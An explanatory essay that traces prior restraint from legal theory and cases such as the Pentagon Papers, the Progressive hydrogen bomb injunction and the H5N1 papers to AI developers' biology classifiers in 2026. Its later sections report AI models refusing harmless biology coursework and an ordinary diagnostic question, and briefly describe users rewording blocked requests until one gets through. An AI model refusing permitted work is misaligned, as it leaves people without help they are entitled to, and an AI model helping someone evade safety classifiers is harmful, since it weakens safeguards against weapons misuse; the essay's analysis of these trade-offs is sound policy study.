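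In "Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint" (*Minnesota Law Review*, 1981), Vincent Blasi looked for what injunctions and licensing have in common. In both, someone judges the words before an audience has received them, so the decision depends on a prediction of harm. Speakers also lose control over the timing and details of what they say. He thought both methods rest on the objectionable premise that speaking on controversial matters is a dangerous activity that needs clearance, rather than a normal part of public life.

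John Jeffries, in "Rethinking Prior Restraint" (1983), accepted most of the case against licensing but denied that it applies to injunctions. A judge ordinarily issues an injunction after hearing both sides, and directs it at particular people and particular material, so everyone else can keep talking. A criminal statute applies to the whole public in general terms. People who are unsure what it forbids may avoid even lawful speech, whereas someone under an injunction at least knows what is forbidden. Heavy penalties can also suppress as much speech as any ban, and few court orders could have frightened London's printers as much as Anderton's execution did in 1693.

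Scordato (1989) argued that the usual definition of prior restraint defies common sense and that the reasons for treating it as worse are incoherent. An injunction, like a criminal law, threatens a penalty for speaking but does not physically prevent it. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, warned that the doctrine has its own drawbacks, because hostility to injunctions can make later punishment look harmless. Even Hughes had quoted a warning that freedom of the press would be "a mockery and a delusion" if officials could punish harmless publications afterwards.

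The critics are right that the details of a restriction matter more than its label. The Minnesota order was harmful largely because it was vague and permanent, and a short order covering one document would have had few of its faults. But Jeffries's argument does not eliminate the harm of delay, since a newspaper loses time even when it wins on appeal. A clear limit also helps a speaker less if the courts will not let him challenge it by violating it. All these writers reasoned mainly from incentives and examples. None measured how much speech each method prevents, which would be very difficult because nobody can count the articles that authors were too afraid to write.

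Jeffries also noticed that almost all the harm from revealing a state secret comes from its first publication. An obscene film may do further harm at each showing, so a court can still achieve something by stopping it after the first night. But an injunction is useless once an enemy knows a troopship's route. A later penalty works only if the threat of it deterred the publisher, so secrets are the hardest case for relying on punishment alone.

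### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the US government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. The court said in a short joint opinion that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it. The justices also wrote separate opinions, in which they disagreed about what would have been enough to justify a ban.

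Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have allowed any injunction against the press. Black thought "security" was too vague a word to override the First Amendment. William Brennan would have allowed an extremely narrow exception. He pointed out that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm, and he refused to base a restraint on "surmise or conjecture". He was prepared to consider restraints on wartime secrets such as troopship movements and perhaps, in peacetime, on information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

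FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study* describes two justices closer to the middle. Potter Stewart asked whether publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, and found that the government had not shown this. Byron White worried about the consequences of publication but agreed that the government had not met its burden. He also said that losing the injunction would not prevent the government from prosecuting the newspapers later. The government never prosecuted them. It did prosecute Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the study, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

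Stewart's wording is still in use. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the current American test for a classic prior restraint, meaning a government ban on publishing particular speech, requires a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The test is hard to meet, but a federal judge found in 1979 that an article about the hydrogen bomb met it, as the next section describes.

The Pentagon Papers were a fairly easy case on the facts. Douglas read the material that the government thought most sensitive and noted that it was "all history, not future events", with nothing more recent than 1968. Numerous copies already existed that no one appeared to control. The decision strongly protects reporting about what a government has done, but it offers much less guidance on a document whose main use is to help someone build a weapon. Although the *Times* won, it had to hold back the story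 for about two weeks.

### Licensing with safeguards

The Supreme Court had not banned licensing altogether. Several states required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and in 1961 the Court declined to rule that this was always unconstitutional. According to *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, an encyclopedia entry on American law, judges tolerated film censorship only because they did not at first regard movies as part of "the press".

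In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, set out to test Maryland's system by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the film as an unobjectionable French picture about the Irish revolution. The state admitted that he would have received a licence if he had applied, but still convicted him for failing to submit the film.

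In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Brennan's opinion cited Emerson and repeated his point about incentives, that "the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's board had no deadline. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court decision came after four months and the film was finally cleared after six. Maryland's top court had overturned the board in every reported case, but there were only three, and distributors presumably appealed the bans they thought they could beat.

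Few distributors had much reason to appeal. One film in one state was seldom worth a lawsuit when the distributor could show it in most of the rest of the country, so a weak decision by the board could easily become final. The Court therefore held that a film-licensing scheme needs three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
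- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any ban before the court decides can only keep things as they are, and only briefly.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model, under which the judge had to rule within two days of the hearing. It also suggested that distributors could submit films well before the opening date, so that a dispute would not delay the first showing. Justices Black and Douglas wanted to forbid film censorship altogether, however fast it was.

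These safeguards address delay, weak procedure and how easily a censor can refuse, but the censor still has to inspect every film. They also made censorship expensive to run. According to the encyclopedia entry, strict procedural rules and the industry's voluntary ratings almost ended it.

### The European position

The European Court of Human Rights applies a more flexible rule. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security. It also expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. The court has held that the article does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". The court considers this especially important for the press, because even a short delay can make news worthless.

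The European court set out this position in 1991 in a case about *Spycatcher*, the memoir by a former British intelligence officer that Bostrom used as an example. In 1986 English courts had stopped the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from reporting the author's allegations. By fourteen votes to ten, the European court accepted the injunctions for the period before the book came out, because the British government had a reasonable case for keeping the material secret until a trial. But the book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and British readers could then import it. The court held unanimously that keeping the injunctions after that violated Article 10.

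An American court applying Brennan's test would probably have refused even the first injunctions, because the government could show only that publication might do harm. Under the European approach, judges give more weight to plausible fears about security, but this lets a government hold back a story for a year. Judges must also reconsider a restraint when circumstances change, because one that was justified while the material was secret can become pointless once anyone can buy it.

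### A checklist for judging a restraint

These arguments and cases suggest questions to ask about any system that blocks information in advance, whoever runs it. A later section applies these questions to AI refusals.

- How much does it cover? A ban on one document does less damage than a system that inspects a whole field.
- Who decides, and what happens to them if they are wrong? People who suffer only for approving too much will refuse too much.
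- Who has to prove the case, and how strong must the evidence be?
- How long does a decision take, and is the material still useful by then?
- Can people tell in advance what is forbidden?
- Do the speaker and the public find out about a refusal and the reasons for it?
- Can someone independent overturn the decision quickly, and at a cost that makes sense when only one item is at stake?
- Can the speaker publish elsewhere, or the audience get the same material from another source? If so, a mistaken ban costs less, but a correct one also prevents less harm.
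- How likely and how serious is the harm, and could anyone repair it afterwards?

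## What happened when governments tried to hold back dangerous science?

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In 2011 it asked that two papers on bird flu omit their methods. The article and the papers were all published in full within a year, but for different reasons.

### Secret from birth

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. Mark and Scher describe how Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers around 1940 so that Nazi Germany would not see them. One paper reported that a common material would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer, and relied for the rest of the war on a substitute they could never get enough of. Nobody can know whether the American result would have corrected them. But the secrecy did little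 to hinder the American project, because its scientists had the result and used it.

Congress put nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making nuclear material or using it for power, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. Passing it on is a crime if the person has reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction.

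At first the government got its way by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. They hoped the public would be more critical of the bomb if it were less mysterious. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months on the article and toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, usually telling people who he was and what he was doing. He never had access to classified weapons documents,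 though someone may have let a secret slip in conversation.

The magazine sent the finished article to the department in February 1979 and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. They had no objection to the rest. The magazine refused the offer and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, said he would have to "think long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. He issued a temporary order blocking publication on 9 March.

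The experts disagreed about whether the information was still secret. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that the main design ideas did not appear in the public literature. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at another government laboratory, disputed the government's claims. Warren decided the matter on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. He also turned down a proposal for an independent panel because he thought it would only produce more opinions.

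In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren sided with the government. He accepted that some of the information was public but found that some vital concepts were not, and that it had taken skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together correctly. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but it might help a medium-sized country avoid false starts and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had built one in the 26 years since the first American test, which suggested to Warren that the information was harder to find than the magazine claimed. Other countries might build one eventually, but he thought even a delay could be very valuable.

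The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers decision. Warren answered that those documents were historical, that the government had given no convincing reason to think publishing them would damage security, and that no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had been involved. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

His main argument was the "disparity of risk" between the two possible errors. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but someone could later correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He offered both sides mediation by a panel of scientists, journalists and a lawyer, but they did not agree to it, so he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the restricted passages.

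Warren was right that the two errors were unequal, but he never estimated how likely the article was to lead to a war. Without such an estimate, the same argument would justify suppressing almost anything with a remote connection to a catastrophe. He formally found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", but his reasoning is full of words like "could" and "possibly". Justice Brennan had rejected that kind of guesswork in the Pentagon Papers case.

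Much of the press sided with the government, or at least wanted the magazine to give up. The *Washington Post*, which had fought for the right to print the Pentagon Papers, told *The Progressive* to "forget about publishing it". Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked those papers, also thought weapon designs should stay secret. Many editors expected the magazine to lose and feared the precedent would weaken everyone's rights.

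### How the case collapsed

The government soon lost control of the information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed reports on hydrogen bomb design on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials said someone had declassified them by mistake. In June Warren kept the injunction in place, ruling that such a mistake did not put the reports in the public domain.

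The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at Argonne, another government laboratory, complained in a letter to a senator that the government's statements in court had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. Bostrom described a similar danger, in which trying to hide something reveals its value. The government classified the letter and got a court order to stop Berkeley's student newspaper from printing more of it, but the newspaper published it in full.

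Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a letter that included a design he had produced without seeing Morland's. The government obtained another order against the Berkeley paper, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter. Officials then asked the courts to dismiss the cases. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the *Progressive* appeal on 1 October, and Morland's article came out in November. The injunction had lasted about six months.

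The Atomic Energy Act also allowed prosecution after publication, but in 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges over either publication. So the government gave up on both prior restraint and prosecution. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still serves as precedent for disputes about classified information. But it is weak precedent, because it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and no higher court decided whether it was correct.

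It is hard to say whether publication did any harm. Experts dispute whether even one country has successfully developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, which fits Warren's view that industry and expertise were the main obstacles. But the article may still have helped weapons programmes, which do not disclose their sources.

### The bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce a similar conflict. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the altered strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".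 Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had produced similar results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, which submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

The journals' editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. The experiments were already finished, and the researchers expected to publish. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at this stage because of a dual-use risk.

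In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against full publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Supporters of the research said it could help with vaccines, treatments, and monitoring wild birds for dangerous mutations. The board did not think those benefits justified the risk of misuse. Accidents at other laboratories trying to copy the work were at first a secondary concern.

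The board could only make recommendations, and the government followed its advice by requesting shortened papers rather than ordering them. A request from the agency that funds the research is hard to ignore, but it is not strictly a prior restraint.

The plan depended on giving certain authorised researchers the full methods, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes. Someone would have had to decide which researchers, in many countries, had a legitimate need for the material and send it to them securely. Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause research of this kind for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they extended the pause, which lasted a year.

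In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva produced a letter calling for full publication, signed by 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers, which had more information about how well the viruses spread. On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and twelve to six in favour of publishing Fouchier's.

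The official explanation was that the work now looked less dangerous. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave a second reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: the board "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them and no agency was willing to do it. Berns was only one member, and the board might have changed its mind about the danger anyway. But his account explains why it did not compromise by, for example, publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and redacting Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

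### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still had to deal with his own government. According to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as their only instrument. European rules require a licence to export certain goods and technology with military uses. The Dutch government applied this requirement to sending a manuscript to a foreign journal, which scientists called censorship.

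CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 17 April that Fouchier intended to submit his revised H5N1 paper without an export licence. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he risked up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence before the end of April. *Science* published the paper in June.

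Erasmus then sued to establish that scientists should not need export licences to publish. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), the court reasoned that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. Fouchier said he was "stunned". CIDRAP News noted in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that the ruling meant similar Dutch studies would need permits too.

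An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 on the grounds that the lower court should never have heard the case, since Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one. That left no lasting answer on whether the demand for a licence was lawful. To get one, a scientist would probably have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prison. The quick approval avoided most of the usual harm of delay, but it also kept the courts from reviewing the licensing rule.

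### Encryption software

American scientists had already challenged export licensing in cryptography, where the risks were less frightening. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The government wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreign governments and criminals, but businesses and ordinary people needed it to protect their messages and payments.

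Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption system called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Posting code online could count as exporting it, which required a licence, so Bernstein argued that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", present it at conferences or publish it. Mark and Scher write that a federal district court accepted his argument that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech.

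An appeal panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999. Officials had no firm deadline for deciding on a licence, and applicants had no proper way to challenge a refusal in court, so the scheme lacked the safeguards that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires. But the appeal court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. As Mark and Scher stress, the case left no binding precedent.

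Bernstein's victory in the lower courts suggests that the *Freedman* safeguards apply to technical information too. It is much weaker evidence about whether judges would protect detailed instructions for a weapon, because his code could help someone hide a message but could not injure anyone by itself.

### What decided the outcomes

In the hydrogen bomb case, it mattered most that other people could work out and print similar material. Warren had a point that a correct synthesis of scattered facts can be more dangerous than the separate facts. But if one amateur can assemble it from open sources, another probably can too, and Hansen did. An injunction against one magazine could delay that discovery by only a few months. The bird flu methods were harder to obtain elsewhere, so publicity had less effect on the outcome of that case.

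Warren issued the injunction against Morland's article because the worst outcome was so terrible, even though he admitted that wise and patriotic people held "diametrically opposite opinions" about it. The biosecurity board changed its advice when new data persuaded most of its members that the danger was lower. Its members could question each other and examine the revised papers, while Warren had to choose between sworn statements from experts whose field he did not know. The board's process was better suited to a technical question, but its vote went from unanimous to split within four months, which shows how unstable such judgements can be.

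Partial release was technically possible in both cases. The government would have let *The Progressive* print everything except the restricted passages, which would have preserved most of the political argument. But the magazine wanted to show that the restricted information was not really secret, and it could hardly do that without printing it. Flu researchers needed the bird flu methods for their work, so the board's plan required a way to share them selectively. Szilard's colleagues had managed this in 1940 because the few people who needed the withheld result were already working together. The flu researchers were spread across many countries, and nobody had built a system for sharing the methods with them before the papers arrived.

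### US policy in late 2026

The current American policy tries to stop the most dangerous research before there is anything to publish. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July, replacing its policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and could have serious consequences for society. The definition of those consequences expressly includes information hazards.

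Scientists who want federal money for research that might fall into this category must first submit a risk assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. An independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy is much less strict about publication and does not require government approval for each paper. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures to review potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's official summary, states that the policy is not meant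 to impede researchers' ability to publish basic or applied research.

Funding agreements can still restrict information. A risk plan may include telling a journal about the work before submitting it, or limits on how researchers share what they learn. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of research. A scientist who accepts these terms may have agreed to restrictions that a court would be reluctant to impose. The policy also leaves export controls in place, so disputes like Fouchier's with the Dutch government remain possible.

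Parts of this system were unfinished when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until detailed requirements were ready. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, and departments until mid-January 2027 to issue their own.

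Reviewing a project before it starts avoids the worst problem of 2011, when officials had to decide what to do with results that already existed. But unlike a ban on publication, wrongly rejecting an experiment prevents anyone from learning the result, including people who could have used it safely. The policy also has large gaps. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including designing new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation.

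## How do AI developers decide which biology questions to answer, and what does it cost?

The American research policy of July 2026 doesn't restrict most purely computational biology, so AI developers largely set their own rules for what biology their models will help with. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, then loosened the block in August. Professional researchers still can't use the model's full abilities in biology unless Anthropic has vetted them.

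### From a written rule to a blocked answer

Anthropic calls the written rules behind its biology classifier a constitution. One rule might allow questions about how a flu vaccine works but restrict questions about altering the virus. For the August version, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them.

Staff then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. Such a classifier learns a general pattern from its examples, so it can misjudge a request that doesn't closely resemble any of them. It also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a system into answering something it should block.

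A trained classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most requests scoring above 70 out of 100 are ones the rules restrict. A developer who blocks only requests above 70 will miss a dangerous one that scores 60 because the user has disguised it. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch that request, but it would also block many harmless ones that score between 40 and 70.

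Anthropic calls this extra band the safety margin. It contains requests that the company considers very likely harmless but blocks anyway, "out of an abundance of caution". False positives therefore come from both the classifier's mistakes and the company's deliberate choice of threshold.

The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. The company argued that users would much rather have an answer from Opus than a refusal. Using a fallback model reduces the danger only while that model is clearly worse than Fable at hazardous biology.

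The model's own training seems to cause few of the mistaken blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions covers Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In Anthropic's standard tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful one-off requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The classifier therefore probably provides much of the protection and causes most of the mistaken blocks.

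### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything at first

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for very risky research, and the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The company asked several AI systems to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's most capable models did better than specialised protein models, though nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. The company found this promising for medicine but worrying, since someone might use the same skill to design a dangerous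 virus. But shell assembly was the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is far from showing that the model could design one.

In September the company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This assessment gives more reason to worry about amateurs than about well-resourced groups, which can hire experts, though the model might still save those groups time.

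Anthropic also wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With a broad classifier, it could immediately sell the model to programmers and everyone else whose work didn't involve biology. Most customers gained from that decision, but people with biology questions were worse off.

### The August update and the current models

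The US government forced Fable 5 offline for part of June, but the broad biology block lasted until 7 August. Anthropic then released a narrower classifier and reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Users could now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

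Anthropic first presented the 85% figure as a cut in biology blocks in general, and Constantin (2026) reported it that way in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both versions could be roughly true if such requests made up nearly all the fallbacks. The August announcement said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how many harmful requests it misses.

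The 85% figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier blocks something outside the restricted category. An honest virologist's question about virology falls inside that category, so blocking it counts as a success. The virologist has still had a harmless request blocked, and the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

Verification for other purposes did not help researchers either. In late August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Lead researchers of laboratories at academic or non-profit institutions could register, but biologists and chemists who qualified could still use only Opus models for professional work. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the same biology safeguards as its predecessor.

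The current version, Claude Fable 5.2, was released in November and still has strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions.

The cheaper models have been catching up, which makes the fallback less useful as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target: 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. On this one test, Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted users. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 stronger safeguards because it was more capable, so some researchers who had relied on Opus found that it blocked them too.

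### What the tests of false positives found

Journalists ran into the original block as soon as Fable 5 came out. Silicon Canals reported that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, the system sent the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about how cancer works, prions and mRNA vaccines. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier triggered on practically the first message of new sessions. These are second-hand anecdotes, and the Silicon Canals article misquotes Anthropic's estimate of how often the safeguards trigger, giving "more than 95%" of sessions instead of "less than 5%".

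*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test. The testers gave both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for AI models, using the first 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
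| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. One blocked question was about natural selection favouring tall giraffes, and another was about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a three-component mixture, which is ordinary physical chemistry.

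The classifier blocked more school biology than virology, and the testers concluded that it was not distinguishing biological concepts from biological research. But with 15 questions per subject, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test does clearly show that the classifier blocked a lot of harmless coursework. It covered one configuration at one point in time, so its rates should not be applied to the classifier Anthropic introduced in August.

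These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because that figure is an average over all users and many sessions have nothing to do with biology. Someone revising for a biology exam would have run into the block constantly.

A student who got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead probably lost very little. But the MMLU test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a blocked question returned only an error message about an apparent policy violation. The testers warned that one such error can stop an entire job shared by several AI agents.

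The fallback also made Fable harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Code switched to Opus, it recorded the change in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

By September, researchers were reporting similar trouble with Opus. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked six models to research a method for finding microbes in patients' samples. Saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open the human cells, and an enzyme then destroys the human DNA so that the microbes' DNA is easier to detect. The researchers wanted to know how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best with a lot of salt.

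Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered and scored 75%. Four open-weight models also answered, some at two levels of effort, and scored between 60% and 85%, with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scoring highest. The refusal cost two cents, while DeepSeek's complete answers cost four or five.

The test used one question and one grader, Quick, who wrote the question and is an expert in the method. The post doesn't mention hiding the models' names from the grader. This is too little evidence to determine which model is best at biology or how often Opus 5.5 refuses such questions. It does show that a researcher with an ordinary diagnostic question could get a good answer from an open-weight model after Anthropic's safeguards had blocked the question.

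The two researchers also complained that the blocks were unpredictable. In one week, an Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA but answered questions about the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Blocks that seem to change from day to day are harder to plan around than a strict rule that users know.

For professional biologists, the greatest harm may be losing access to the strongest model. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 targets, outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically. A laboratory without access might have to make and test several times as many designs to get as many successes. But Opus 5.5's high score suggests that ordinary models can catch up with restricted ones within months, so part of the harm is a delay in getting the same capabilities.

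### Why an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent people

Even a very good classifier will block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones if dangerous requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer receives 10 million biology requests in a month, 100 of them from people planning serious harm. If the classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and only 1% of the harmless ones, it will block 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

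| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier blocks about 1,050 harmless requests for every dangerous one. In general, if p is the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous requests the classifier blocks, and f the share of harmless requests it blocks, then the dangerous share of everything blocked is

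ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here, about 0.1% of blocked requests are dangerous. Cutting the false positive rate by 85%, to 0.15%, would still leave about 158 harmless requests blocked for every dangerous one. To block no more harmless requests than dangerous ones, the classifier could block only about one harmless request in 105,000.

The same arithmetic shows the drawback of a very broad block. If the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 90% of harmless ones, it stops four more dangerous requests than before, but also about 8.9 million more harmless ones. The average for the whole system obscures this, so a developer choosing a threshold should look at how many more requests of each kind are blocked at each further step.

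The example also favors the classifier by treating each request separately. A determined person will reword a blocked request and try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, and a string of blocked requests may draw the developer's attention, but the catch rate per request still overstates how many people the system stops.

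Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person, whereas this hypothetical classifier blocks more than a thousand innocent requests to stop one dangerous one. The comparison is partly unfair, because a blocked question is a much smaller injury than a criminal conviction, and a successful biological attack would be much worse than most crimes. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the blocked dangerous requests would have caused and how much each innocent user loses.

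### General answers and open weights

A developer can reduce the harm of mistaken blocks by giving partial answers. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, models may give vetted institutions "more detailed responses in dual-use areas". Other users can presumably get more general answers in those areas, though OpenAI's description of the program doesn't mention such answers or rule out refusals. Even for vetted institutions, the models still block content related to making weapons.

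A general answer to the vaccine technician who wanted to grow flu virus might outline the egg method but leave out the working details. That would satisfy a student and give an attacker little, but the technician would still lack the guide. Users also may not realise that anything is missing, whereas Fable's fallback notice alerts them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but gives no rate to compare with Anthropic's.

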